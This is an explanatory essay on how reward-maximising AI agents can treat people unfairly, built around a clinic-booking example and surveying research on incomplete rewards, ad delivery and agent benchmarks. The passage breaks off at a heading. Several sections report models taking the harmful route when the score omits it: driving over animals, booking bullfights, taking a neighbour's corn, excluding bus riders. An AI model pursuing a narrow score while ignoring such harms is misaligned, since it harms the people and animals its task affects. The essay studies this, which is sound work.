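Measuring the access gap also requires knowing which group each patient belongs to. The clinic knows that 100 of its 200 patients got a slot. Suppose it knows from a survey that 50 of the 200 take the bus and the rest drive, but not which patients are which. Anywhere from none to all of the riders could have slots, so the drivers' rate could be anywhere from 67% down to 33%. The gap could therefore range from 67 points in the drivers' favour to 67 points in the riders' favour.

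Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, show how proxies can narrow the range of possible gaps between two groups' outcomes. One dataset contains the decisions and the proxies, and another the proxies and the groups. Together, they limit how far the two groups' outcomes can differ within each value of the proxy. Adding up these limits across proxy values gives the smallest and largest gap consistent with both datasets.

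Suppose that 60 of the clinic's patients live on an estate at the end of the bus line, and that 48 of them take the bus, according to the survey. Only 8 patients on the estate got slots, so at most 8 of those riders did. Only 2 riders live elsewhere, so at most 10 of the 50 riders, or 20%, have slots, compared with at least 60% of drivers. The gap between drivers and riders is therefore between 40 and 67 percentage points. The clinic still can't identify which patients ride the bus, but it knows that its schedule has a serious problem.

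A single estimate would require a further assumption, for instance that riders and drivers on the same estate were equally likely to get slots. That assumption would put the gap at 46 points, when the true figure is 67. Estimates can also be too high. Lenders and regulators in the United States often estimate race from surname and address, and Kallus and colleagues cite earlier work on mortgages in which guessing race tended to overstate the disparity. Collecting more data of the same kind would not reveal the true gap, because the two datasets would be compatible with many different gaps even if both were infinitely large.

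How much a range reveals depends on the proxy. For mortgage applications, Kallus and colleagues used the applicants' county and income as proxies for race. The ranges were wide, and the researchers could not rule out a gap of zero in any comparison of one racial group with the rest. They also studied a formula for prescribing warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, using data on 4,891 patients. Here the proxies were genetic variants that affect the right dose and correlate strongly with race. Among patients who needed a high dose, the researchers found that the formula was less likely to recommend one to Asian patients than to others, but they could not tell whether it served White or Black patients better.

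### The case for withholding attributes

It can still make sense to keep sensitive facts from an agent. Doing so prevents one kind of discrimination, in which the decision-maker sees a person's race or sex and treats that person worse because of it. It also protects against bad instructions. Wu and colleagues' agents could favour women when told to, but an agent that did not know the students' sex would have had to guess it to follow that instruction.

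Privacy concerns also keep fairness-relevant features out of records and models. Kallus and colleagues note that many American health plans lack data on race partly because patients fear discrimination if they disclose it. Withholding it may be sensible, especially when patients can't control who will read the record later. The law often limits the collection or use of such data too. American lenders can't legally collect applicants' race for car loans or credit cards, though they can for mortgages. In Europe, states that follow privacy laws such as the GDPR have barred gender, age and ethnicity from the models that profile jobseekers, according to IZA World of Labor (2021), a publication on labour economics.

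These are good reasons to limit who sees an attribute, but they don't require hiding it from everyone. Dwork and colleagues separate the party that holds the data from the company that wants to classify people. The company states what it wants, and the data holder classifies people under a fairness constraint, so the company doesn't need the attributes.

The clinic could make a similar division. To book riders into suitable slots, the agent needs only each patient's attendance rates for early and late appointments. It doesn't need to know who takes the bus, why they take it, or who is disabled. A separate auditor could hold that information and check the finished schedules for a gap. The agent couldn't detect the gap itself, so the riders would depend on the auditor to look for it and on the clinic to act on the findings.

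## What the reward does not count

Suppose the clinic improves its lookup tool so that the agent can see the time of every slot and which patients take the bus, but still scores the agent on kept appointments. The agent now has the information it needs to make a fair schedule, but its score does not reward fairness.

### A tie, and a small cost that breaks it

Any schedule that fills all 100 slots and keeps riders out of the early ones scores 90, whether it includes no riders or all 50. The agent's choice among these schedules must therefore depend on something other than the score, perhaps the order in which the database lists the patients. Even a lottery could put riders at a disadvantage. If the agent gave the early slots to drivers and drew lots for the late ones among the remaining 150 patients, riders would get about 17 slots. A third of riders would have an appointment, compared with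 56% of drivers.

Very small penalties can break a tie like this. If the clinic deducts 0.001 points for every text message the agent sends, and booking a rider takes one extra message to confirm the bus, a schedule with 25 riders in late slots scores 0.025 points less than one with no riders. An agent that strictly maximises its score would exclude every rider to avoid that deduction.

### When fairness costs points

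If all 100 slots are early, the schedules no longer tie. Giving riders their proportional share yields 75 × 0.9 + 25 × 0.5 = 80 kept appointments, ten fewer than the all-driver schedule. Each slot that goes to a rider instead of a driver reduces kept appointments by 0.4.

In this case the riders do worse as the agent gets better at its job. An agent that picked 100 names at random would give riders 25 slots on average and score about 80. A manager who compared the two scores would replace it with the agent that scores 90 and books no riders.

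The ten appointments are a real loss, unlike the five that the agent wrongly reported when it could not see the slot times. A clinic might reasonably decide that ten more patients seeing a doctor matters more than who they are, or that no group should have a zero chance of an appointment. But a score that counts only kept appointments gives the riders' access a weight of zero, whether or not anyone at the clinic has considered the question.

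### Why uncounted goods run down

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general result about such conflicts. In its model, a person cares about L features of the world, each measured by a number s_i, and the person's utility U(s) rises with every feature. The constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible. C also rises with every feature, so each feature uses up some of a shared resource, and once that resource runs out, more of one feature means less of another. Each feature also has a minimum value, b_i.

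The person gives an agent a reward that depends on only J of the L features and increases as any of those J features increases. The agent then keeps changing the world to make the reward as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted feature is at its floor. To see why, suppose some omitted feature were above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly to free some of the shared resource, then use that resource to raise a feature that the reward counts. This would increase the reward, so the world had not settled.

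The floor of an omitted feature may be tolerable. The second theorem says the loss has no limit if, for every level of utility u, the set of possible states at least as good as u is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, optimising any incomplete reward eventually takes utility below any given level, provided that the floor of an omitted feature is low enough. Otherwise, the guarantee fails for some incomplete reward. Together with some technical assumptions, the condition is met when returns diminish, so that each further unit of a good adds less utility for the resource it takes.

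Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends posts. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

Suppose that each good starts at 4 and cannot fall below 0. Total utility is 16, and the squares add up to 64, which leaves some slack. The system can raise revenue and engagement to about 5.8 each without reducing the other two, which brings utility to 19.7. After that, it can raise the reward only by reducing diversity and well-being. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero. Utility is then 14.1, lower than at the start, but the reward has risen throughout, from 8 to 14.1, so anyone monitoring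 only the reward would have missed the decline.

### Where the result stops

The assumption about shared resources explains the difference between the clinic's two cases. When there are late slots, riders can have up to 50 of them without reducing the number of kept appointments. Their access doesn't compete with what the reward counts, so the theorem doesn't apply and the score is tied. When every slot is early, each slot given to a rider reduces the number of kept appointments by 0.4. By the same reasoning as in the first theorem, riders then lose slots one at a time until they have none. The second theorem adds little here, because the clinic's loss is limited to 50 riders going without an appointment.

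The loss of utility can also disappear if the goods are perfect substitutes. Suppose utility is x + y, which cannot exceed 10. An agent rewarded for x alone will push y as low as possible, but utility stays at 10.

The result also depends on the agent being free to change everything and on nobody revising the reward. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that utility rises if the agent can hold the omitted features constant. It can also rise if the person keeps updating the reward to cover the goods that currently matter most per unit of resource. In that case, the agent must waste no resources and must change the world slowly relative to the updates. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, a 2026 paper on misspecified objectives, lists their work among proposals to limit how hard an agent optimises. The agent that draws names out of a hat is an extreme example of that approach.

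The theorems are further limited for questions of fairness because they describe losses to the person who wrote the reward, whose utility is U. If the clinic's manager doesn't care about bus riders, the reward omits nothing he values. He gets what he wanted, and the riders still get no slots. The theorems apply to the riders only if the manager cares about them, or if U represents what the clinic ought to care about.

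### Tracing an incentive on a diagram

An incomplete reward can also push an agent to treat people differently by race or disability, even if the agent never sees either. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) provides a way to detect this before anyone builds the system. It uses a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for facts about the world, the agent's decision and its reward. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an arrow from a fact to the decision means the agent observes that fact.

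In one of the paper's examples, a university uses a model to predict applicants' grades and rewards it for accuracy. In the diagram, arrows run from race to high school, from high school to education quality, and from education quality to the actual grade. The model observes each applicant's high school and gender, so both have arrows to the predicted grade. The actual and predicted grades both have arrows to accuracy. Gender has no other arrows because it doesn't affect performance in this imagined group. Race has no arrow to the predicted grade because the model doesn't observe it.

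The first step in finding the incentives is to delete the arrow from any observation that cannot improve the score once the model has the others. This removes the arrow from gender but keeps the one from high school. The next step is to look for a path of arrows from each sensitive attribute to the decision. Race has a path through high school, but gender has none. The diagram therefore allows a response incentive on race, which means that every policy with the best possible score would make a different prediction for some applicant if that applicant's race were different. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an incentive exists if and only if every best-scoring policy is counterfactually unfair.

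A list of the model's inputs would suggest the opposite, since it includes gender but not race. At the clinic, disability affects how a patient travels, which affects their attendance record and, in turn, the booking. Hiding the attendance record from the agent would block this influence, just as hiding the high school would at the university, but the agent would lose useful information.

A designer can draw the diagram knowing only which variables affect which, without data on how large the effects are. The diagram therefore shows only that an incentive can exist, not how strong it is. It also depends on the designer getting the causes right.

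A response incentive also doesn't distinguish between excluding people and accommodating them. When the clinic has both early and late slots, every schedule with the best score, 90, keeps riders out of the early ones. All of these schedules therefore depend on how patients travel, including the one that gives all 50 riders a late slot. A response incentive is a reason to inspect a schedule, but it doesn't prove that it is unfair.

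Everitt and colleagues also define an instrumental control incentive, which exists when an agent can raise its reward by influencing something. On the diagram, a path must run from the decision, through that thing, to the reward. At the clinic, how long riders go without a doctor is not on such a path, because the bookings affect it but it doesn't affect the score. A designer who checked only for these incentives would miss the harm to riders, because it is a side effect.

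### Gaps that training adds

Ashurst, Carey and colleagues (2022) show in *Why Fair Labels Can Yield Unfair Predictions* that a model can be less fair than the outcomes it learns from, although people often blame unfair predictions on unfair training data. They compare the gap between two groups in the labels, the true outcomes that the model learns to predict, with the gap in the model's predictions. If the gap in predictions is larger, the model has introduced unfairness.

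In one example, a model predicts whether job applicants will pass a test, using only their degree. Among the men, 80% studied mathematics and 20% statistics, while for women the proportions are reversed. Mathematics graduates pass 51% of the time and statistics graduates 49%, so the men's pass rate is 1.2 percentage points higher than the women's.

If the model has to answer yes or no and is scored on the proportion of answers it gets right, its best policy is to predict that every mathematician will pass and every statistician will fail. It then predicts a pass for 80% of the men and 20% of the women, so the gap grows from 1.2 points to 60. If the model instead gives probabilities, and training penalises the squared error, it will answer 0.51 for mathematicians and 0.49 for statisticians, and the gap will stay at 1.2 points.

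Something similar happens at the clinic, where drivers and riders differ by 20 points in past attendance. Because each patient either gets a slot or doesn't, and the agent fills the slots from the top of the ranking, the gap in access is 67 points.

Scoring probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers does not always prevent this. In another example, equal numbers of men and women have high musical aptitude, and both groups are equally likely to pass the final test of a music course. The model's only input is the result of an initial test, which all of the talented men pass but only 90% of the talented women. The labels have no gap between men and women, but when training penalises squared error, the best predictions favour men by 4 points. The model's predictions would be more accurate if its input included gender, because it could then correct for the bias in the initial test.

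Giving the model the protected attribute removes the gap. Ashurst and colleagues prove that a model with access to this attribute has no incentive to introduce this kind of gap, provided that predicting the expected outcome earns the best score. Women benefit as a group, but not every woman does. The predicted chance of passing the course rises from about 0.10 to 0.14 for women who failed the initial test, but falls slightly, from 0.905 to 0.903, for women who passed it. The guarantee also no longer holds if someone later uses a cut-off to turn the probabilities into yes-or-no decisions.

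To estimate how common such gaps are, the researchers generated random causal models that met their conditions for a gap to be possible. With right-or-wrong scoring, 20% of 1,000 models introduced a gap of more than one percentage point, compared with 16% under the better-behaved kind of scoring rule. Random models may not resemble real hiring or lending, so these figures mainly show that the conditions can hold without a noticeable gap.

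A smaller overall gap can also hide a problem. Suppose reviewers value degrees in mathematics and statistics equally, at 5 points, but unfairly add a point for men and deduct one for women. If 80% of mathematicians are men and 80% of statisticians are women, a model given only the degree will score mathematicians at 5.6 and statisticians at 4.4. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 2 points to 0.72, but the model now marks down everyone who studied statistics because most of them are women.

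### Job adverts on Facebook

Online advertising offers evidence from systems in use. When a user opens a page, the platform holds an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person, combining each advertiser's bid with a prediction of how the person will respond. Neither the bid nor the prediction measures whether men and women see a job advert equally often.

Lambrecht and Tucker (2019, *Algorithmic Bias?*) ran a Facebook advert in 191 countries for information about careers in science and technology. They targeted it at both men and women aged 18 or over. Men saw it about 2.53 million times and women about 1.98 million times. Women who saw the advert clicked on it more often than men did (0.167% of the time, compared with 0.131%), so a lack of interest among women does not explain the gap. The gap was also unrelated to national figures on women's education, employment or equality.

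Lambrecht and Tucker concluded that women saw the careers advert less because advertisers pay more to reach them. Shops compete to reach women, who make many household purchases, so an algorithm that looks for cheap clicks shows the advert more often to men. Showing it to women cost only a tiny fraction of a cent more, according to Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men*. As with the clinic's text messages, a small cost can matter if the score includes nothing to offset it.

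An advertiser who checked only total clicks would have thought that the campaign had reached both sexes equally. The figures for each age group add up to 3,570 clicks from men and 3,507 from women. Women saw the advert less often but were more likely to click when they did, which almost made up the difference.

The field test did not vary prices, so the explanation relies on the observation that the extra cost of reaching women was especially high in the age group where they were most under-represented. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested the idea more directly by running the same advert with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the audience at very low budgets and under 45% at high ones, as one would expect if an advertiser with a small budget loses the auctions for women.

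Ali and colleagues found a second cause, the platform's predictions of who would find an advert relevant. They advertised eleven kinds of job to the same audience at the same time, with the same budget, so that every advert faced the same competition. Each job had five versions with different pictures. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% White for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashiers, and 75% Black for taxi drivers.

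The researchers tested whether these differences arose because the platform was following users' reactions, such as men clicking more on some adverts. They took pictures likely to appeal to men or to women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw only a white square. The adverts still went to different audiences, much as they did with the pictures visible, so software must have been classifying the pictures and choosing the audience before users reacted.

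Facebook doesn't report the race of an advert's audience, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from where their adverts were shown. They used North Carolina voter records to build an audience of White voters from some areas and Black voters from others. About 10% of deliveries fell outside these areas. The researchers caution that their results describe their own adverts, not job adverts in general, and the results only cover Facebook as it was in 2019. The experiments also don't show how accurate the platform's predictions were. But even if fewer women than men want to work in the lumber industry, the women who do can't respond to adverts they aren't shown.

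Lambrecht and Tucker tried to correct the imbalance by running separate campaigns for men and women. The platform rejected this because American law forbids aiming a job advert at only one sex. A shop could still target women, and so raise the price of reaching them, but the careers website could not target women to offset this.

### From adverts to language-model agents

These platforms don't use language models to choose who sees an advert. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also studies agents that don't use language models. They learned to collect resources in a simulated game where some of them moved more slowly. When training rewarded only what each agent collected, the results were less fair on all three of the researchers' measures than when training also penalised disparities. This supports the general argument,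 but these agents had only the reward to guide them.

*Governing AI Agents* (2025) cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model in discussing AI agents with incomplete goals, and predicts that the problem will be greatest in situations the designers did not foresee. That may be right, but the theorems assume an agent that optimises only its reward. A language model has also learned from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about fairness, and its score may be only a sentence in its instructions. If told to maximise kept appointments, it might detect the tie and give the riders late slots without being asked, or it might pursue only the score, as the theorems assume.

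The clinic could find out by running its agent many times on the version of the problem where the best schedules all tie at 90. The number of riders the agent booked would then depend on something other than the score. A lottery would give riders about 17 of the late slots. If the agent regularly booked many more riders than that, the clinic could remove the late slots and see how many kept appointments the agent would give up to include riders.

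## Whether language-model agents notice and act on what is at stake

Suppose the clinic's agent can now read patients' notes, and in one of them the receptionist has written "comes in on the number 14". The agent may or may not name the bus when the manager asks which facts matter for sharing out the slots, bring it up when nobody asks, or give the patient a late slot. If it does give the patient a late slot, it may stop doing so when the manager describes the same job in different words.

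An agent can do one of these things and fail at another. It could write a thoughtful paragraph about public transport and then fill the day's slots with drivers, or give riders late slots without saying why. Most experiments on language models test only one or two of these abilities, and good results on one are easy to mistake for good results on the rest.

### Naming what matters when asked

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, gave six language models short stories containing a moral problem and asked which features were morally relevant, how much each mattered and why, what the overall judgement should be, and what further information would help. Members of the public answered the same questions. In each of two experiments, almost 600 other people then compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one on each point.

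The first experiment used twelve stories from published collections. Four of the six models were better than the humans at naming relevant features, and no model did significantly worse than the humans on any point. The second experiment used twelve new stories without morally loaded words, in which the relevant facts appeared among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than the humans at naming relevant features in these stories. The other three did about as well as the humans.

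These gaps are modest. The researchers estimated a coefficient β for each model, and the probability that a judge prefers the model's answer to the human one is 1/(1 + e^(−β)). That probability is 41% for Claude (β = −0.35), 45% for Gemini (β = −0.21) and 47% for DeepSeek (β = −0.14). It is 58% for GPT-4o (β = 0.33), the best model in the first experiment.

The researchers also compared each model's first answer to a story with the best of several human answers, so the models were up against better answers than a typical lay person would give. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why some models fell behind only in the second. Professional philosophers, who took part in the second experiment, did no better than the lay people. Perhaps lay people are good at this task, or perhaps lay judges don't reward what philosophers add.

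A later study by some of the same researchers, *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (Kilov, Guyot and colleagues, 2026), reached more optimistic conclusions. It introduced MORPH-1K, a test of 1,000 short cases written by GPT-5.4. The researchers added material that should make no moral difference, such as an unrelated anecdote, irrelevant details or an old chat history. Eight newer models listed all the morally relevant features of each case, with and without the added material.

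To compare the lists without a human or a model as judge, the researchers used software that turns text into numbers representing its meaning, then measured how similar the numbers were, with 1 as the maximum. Pairs of lists about unrelated cases averaged between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, and the researchers treated this as a floor. Lists about the same case with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86. The number of features often changed, but their content stayed much the same. A far smaller model scored at or below the floor in several conditions, so the measure can detect at least some failures.

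High similarity means that a model's answers are stable, but they could still be incomplete. If a model leaves the bus out of both lists, the omission doesn't lower its score. Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and give the example of a model that produces the same generic list every time. Their floor would reveal that problem, since the model's lists for unrelated cases would be just as similar, but it wouldn't help detect a model that responds to each case and keeps missing the same kind of fact.

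The two studies' results may also differ because of the wording of their test cases. The 2025 stories had their morally loaded words removed, whereas MORPH-1K uses cases selected with a dictionary of moral language, favouring the clearest examples. Noise may have little effect when the relevant sentence still contains a word like "betrayed". The line about the number 14 contains no such word. This explanation is untested, and the newer models may just be better.

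Both studies include the relevant features in the text and prompt the model to identify them, so it doesn't have to think of looking for them on its own. Adding noise tests whether a model can ignore irrelevant facts, not whether it can realise that a fact is missing. The clinic's original agent could have scored perfectly on MORPH-1K and still not known about the buses, because it saw only an attendance rate of 0.7.

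### Raising a concern unasked

Morla and colleagues come closer to testing whether a model notices that information is missing. In one condition of AgentFairBench, the model could request one more piece of information before deciding. Claude Haiku did so in 8% to 17% of hiring decisions and Llama 3.1 8B in 42% to 50%, depending on the race and gender that the applicant's name suggested. The researchers found no consistent difference between the groups of names.

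Models evidently differ a great deal in how readily they ask for more information. But these requests went unanswered, and the researchers recorded only whether a model asked, not what it asked for. An agent at the clinic that often made such requests might be asking about the bus or for a phone number.

*Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with working tools and an unmentioned harm, though the harm is to animals. Ten models acted as booking agents that could search for experiences, read the details, check availability and buy tickets. In one of the thirteen scenarios, a customer wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville and says nothing about animals. The agent finds seven options, including a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, and a flamenco show.

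An agent choosing at random would avoid the harmful options 65% of the time across all the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the ten models, avoided them 64.7% of the time, while GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 did so only 19% of the time. Varying the prices, the ratings and the order of the options did not remove the effect.

The random baseline probably makes the models look worse than they are. The researchers wrote the harmful option to be the closest match to the customer's request, so an agent that gave customers what they asked for would also score below 65%. A second condition gives better evidence. The researchers kept the requests and options but replaced the neutral booking company with one that prefers experiences that are good for people, animals and places. All ten models then avoided harm more often. Their scores rose by 17 to 77 percentage points, or 48 on average, and Opus 4.8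 reached 94%.

Most of the models could therefore recognise the harm but didn't act on it until their instructions mentioned animals, which is a fairly strong hint. The equivalent at the clinic would be an instruction saying that the clinic cares about patients who rely on buses, but a manager who knew to write that would already have noticed the problem. A general instruction to be fair might be less effective.

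The experiment can't distinguish an agent that recognised the cruelty of a bullfight and booked it anyway from one that never considered the cruelty. The agents were supposed to book without asking the customer anything further, and the score depends only on which ticket they bought.

Models may be more likely to notice harms that have had more publicity. With the neutral company, they avoided harm 83% of the time when the harmful option was swimming with dolphins in Hawaii, but 1% of the time when it was a marine park in Orlando. Brazilek and colleagues measured publicity as the share of news coverage, internet searches and encyclopaedia text about each activity that concerned animal welfare. It had a rank correlation of 0.58 with how often models avoided harm, though this is weak evidence because there were only thirteen scenarios. If the same is true of fairness, models would respond more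 readily to well-known problems, such as racial bias in hiring, than to obscure ones, such as the time of the first bus in one town.

### Acting when the harm is in view

An agent may see a harm and still choose not to use resources to avoid it. *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a game in which a model directs two tractors harvesting corn. When something blocks the route, the tractor stops and the model chooses whether to drive over it or swerve. The model loses no fuel by driving over an animal, usually 2 units by swerving, and 10 units by hitting a rock. Nine models made 7,201 decisions in total, and all nine avoided almost every rock, so they understood the fuel penalties.

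The researchers gave the models one of two briefings, neither of which mentioned animals. The neutral one said the crew's score depended on crops and teamwork. The other added morality as a third criterion, without defining it, and told the model to behave as a moral agent should.

Under the neutral briefing, the six models that reasoned before answering all drove over more than 84% of the animals they met, and three drove over every one. When the briefing mentioned morality, five of the six drove over fewer than 6%, while the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash, drove over 39%. The two models without a reasoning mode drove over at least 88% under both briefings. Claude Sonnet 5 is not counted among the six because its reasoning was effectively off during its neutral run.

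When the briefing mentioned morality, Claude Haiku 4.5 described one pig as "a living creature" and accepted a loss to go around it. Under the neutral briefing, it called the same pig "just an obstacle" and drove on. Under that same neutral briefing, DeepSeek V3.1 considered that it might be supposed to avoid animals, but noted that the briefing mentioned no penalty and continued.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe an agent that pursues only its reward, and these models fit that description quite well under the neutral briefing. Even the good behaviour may have been an attempt to score on the morality criterion. Brazilek and colleagues say they can't tell from their data whether the criterion worked as an incentive or as a reminder that consequences matter. When the researchers told Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5 that the treatment of animals counted towards the score, each model drove over fewer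 than 1% of the animals.

The briefing also told the models that anything other than a rock is "flattened for free". A model might take this as permission, or as a sign that nothing in the game is real. The results show how models respond to this briefing, and instructions for real drivers would probably not describe animals that way.

HarvestBench measures harm to animals, not unfairness, but its game also lets the models take from another person by harvesting a neighbour's corn. All the models took some. Under the morality briefing, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took a little over a third of it, and the others took more than half. Adding morality to the briefing had a large effect on how the models treated the animals, but no significant effect on how much corn they took.

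Brazilek and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how the choice is presented. When the tractor reaches an animal, it stops and the model is prompted to decide what to do, whereas the neighbour's corn is only one entry in a list of destinations. But the game doesn't isolate the cause, because the corn was also easier to reach on most trips, and some models may treat theft as less serious than killing.

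If the suggestion is right, it matters for the clinic, where the choice resembles the corn more than the pig. The agent sees a slot and a list of patients, and the booking software never prompts it to decide whether to leave out the bus riders. Giving any one slot to a driver is reasonable, so the unfairness appears only when somebody looks at all 100 bookings together.

About 22% of swerves in the game used no extra fuel, so sparing the animal did not lower the score. These cases resemble the clinic's tied schedules. Some models still drove over animals in them, even when morality was mentioned, and their reasoning suggested indifference more than a wish to do harm. An agent that can help bus riders without lowering its score may likewise fail to do so. It is harder to infer how often that would happen, because a pig in the road is far more vivid than a patient missing from a schedule.

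Another comparison supports treating these abilities as separate. Of the four models in both the travel test and HarvestBench, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best at avoiding harmful bookings and the worst at sparing animals.

### Decisions about people

AgentFairBench, which covers 7,909 decisions, shows how hard it can be to measure fairness directly. Morla and colleagues scored each applicant under six names, two for each of three racial groups, and measured the difference between the highest and lowest scores. Some difference is inevitable because a model may give identical applications different scores, so the researchers needed to know how much of it was noise.

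In an early draft they compared the spread across the six names with the difference between two repeated runs. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which they took for substantial discrimination. Nearly all of this apparent discrimination was an artefact of the comparison, because the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually further apart than any two random numbers. Suppose a model's scores for one application vary randomly with a standard deviation of 4 points. Even if the name makes no difference, two runs will differ by 4.5 points on average, while six runs will span about 10.1, which is 2.25 times as much.

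The corrected method compares the spread across six names with the spread across six repeated runs. In the 23 combinations of model, task and prompt with a stable noise estimate, the median ratio of name spread to noise was 0.88, so the spread across names was usually no larger than noise would produce. It was clearly larger in two combinations, but no group consistently did better.

A small bias can be consistent without widening the spread, so the researchers also tested whether the same groups tended to score high or low. They shuffled the names within each application many times and checked how often chance produced such a strong pattern. After correction for the number of tests, the pattern was statistically significant in four of 34 combinations, all in hiring. In all four, names suggesting a white man received the lowest scores, the opposite of what such studies usually look for. The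 gap between the highest and lowest groups ranged from 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100.

Even a gap of this size can affect decisions near a cut-off. In one of the four combinations, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with white men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. These figures come from 24 invented applicants, and each group had only five names, so the effect of particular names could look like an effect of race or gender. Morla and colleagues present their work as a measuring instrument and do not claim a general finding about agents.

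The results are somewhat reassuring about how these four models react to names, but not about how they handle hidden features, because the application contained everything relevant to the decision.

### Judging a share without seeing the others

Hiding other people's shares can change what a model considers fair. *Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to imagine being one of four pirates dividing ten items of treasure, and compared their answers with those of 150 people given the same problems.

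In one of the problems, the treasure is worth $236 to the pirate, who receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 together. This share is proportional because it is more than a quarter of the total, and four people are dividing the treasure. The other three receive the remaining $163, but the pirate can't tell whether one of them got a better bundle without knowing how it was split. If their bundles are worth $90, $40 and $33 to the pirate, the pirate's share is still proportional, but the pirate envies the person with the $90 bundle. Economists call an allocation envy-free if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own.

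Some participants saw only their own bundle, while others saw everyone's. Each had to say whether their own bundle was acceptable. The table shows the percentage who said yes, for comparable kinds of allocation.

| Who judged | Others' shares hidden | Others' shares shown |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 80% | 86% |
| Phi-4-14B | 36% | 69% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4% | 43% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 77% | 73% |
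| DeepSeek-R1 | 33% | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34% | 19% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 33% | 19% |

Three models became more accepting when they could see the other shares, while the three most advanced reasoning models became less accepting. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to these models now seeing a bundle they preferred. The differences for humans and DeepSeek-70B are not statistically significant.

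The researchers also examined the written reasoning of three models, using another language model to label the standard of fairness behind each answer. When the other shares were hidden, the models mostly checked whether they had received a quarter of the value. When they could see the other bundles and how much each pirate valued them, they mostly checked for envy. Hiding information changed the standard the models used, which a "yes" answer alone would not show.

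The pirates were recipients, so the study bears most directly on agents that accept or reject offers on someone's behalf. A patient's assistant might consider an appointment in three weeks reasonable if it didn't know that everyone else had one within days. The clinic's agent allocates appointments rather than receiving them, but it could make a similar mistake if its tool returned only the patients at the top of a ranking. The pirates also had equal claims to the treasure, whereas patients may differ in how urgently they need a doctor.

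### Whether good conduct survives new wording

The HarvestBench briefing contained four lines about driving the tractor, left over from an earlier version of the game. They covered details such as how much fuel each move uses and what the tractor flattens, but didn't mention animals. When morality was named, Claude Sonnet 5 drove over about 3% of animals without these lines and 18% with them. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 4% and 39%.

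The effect did not appear when the researchers gave Gemini a passage of the same length about the weather and the radio, which suggests that longer instructions weren't simply diluting the moral criterion. Adding back any one of the four lines also had little effect. With all four, Gemini's reasoning referred more often to the rule about flattening things without penalty and less often to morality. Brazilek and colleagues think that operating instructions lead the model to reason like the driver of a machine, though they accept that their runs don't establish the cause. The models that already spared nearly every animal changed much less.

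Instructions against bias may be fragile in a similar way. According to Morla and colleagues, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that telling a model not to discriminate reduced disparities in simplified hiring tasks but stopped working once the researchers added realistic detail. The clinic's agent would also need detailed instructions, such as how to cancel a booking, how long a consultation lasts and what to do when a doctor is ill, and a sentence about fairness would be only a small part of them. A clinic that tested that sentence on its own could get a much better result than it would in use.

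The wording of the question can matter too. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, compared positive and negative versions of the same stereotype, such as "men are more rational than women" and "women are more emotional than men". They define framing disparity as

FD = Bias(P⁺) − Bias(P⁻),

where P⁺ is a set of positively worded questions, P⁻ is a set of negatively worded ones, and Bias is whatever score the test normally uses. An FD of zero means that the wording makes no difference to the amount of bias.

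In one test, models answer questions about short scenarios that leave out the information needed, so the correct answer is "unknown". A model scores above zero if it tends to guess in line with a stereotype and below zero if it tends to guess against it. On questions about disability, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored −13 with positive wording and 28 with negative wording. The average, about 7, would suggest a slight bias and hide the fact that the model leaned against stereotypes with positive wording and more strongly towards them with negative wording.

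Across eight models, bias on this test was on average about twice as large with negative wording as with positive wording. In a second test, which counted harmful replies to open-ended requests, all eight models did worse with positive wording, so no way of phrasing a question is generally safe. Lim and colleagues also found that existing methods for reducing bias lowered average bias but did not reliably close the gap between wordings. Their main results come from fairly small models answering questions, so the size of the effect may be different for large models working as agents.

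However, answers can change without being inconsistent. Han and colleagues asked some participants whether their share was acceptable and others whether they wanted to keep it or swap with another pirate, and counted a refusal to swap as a sign that the share was fair. From the first question to the second, the proportion who found their share fair fell from 73% to 31% among humans and rose from 25% to 46% for DeepSeek-R1. Han and colleagues point out that these are different decisions, since someone can be content with a share and still prefer another.

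The clinic's two questions, about how to get the best attendance and about who should go without, describe the same decision. If an agent chose different patients depending on which question it received, as people might through ethical fading, that would be a failure.

### A test with an unmentioned bus

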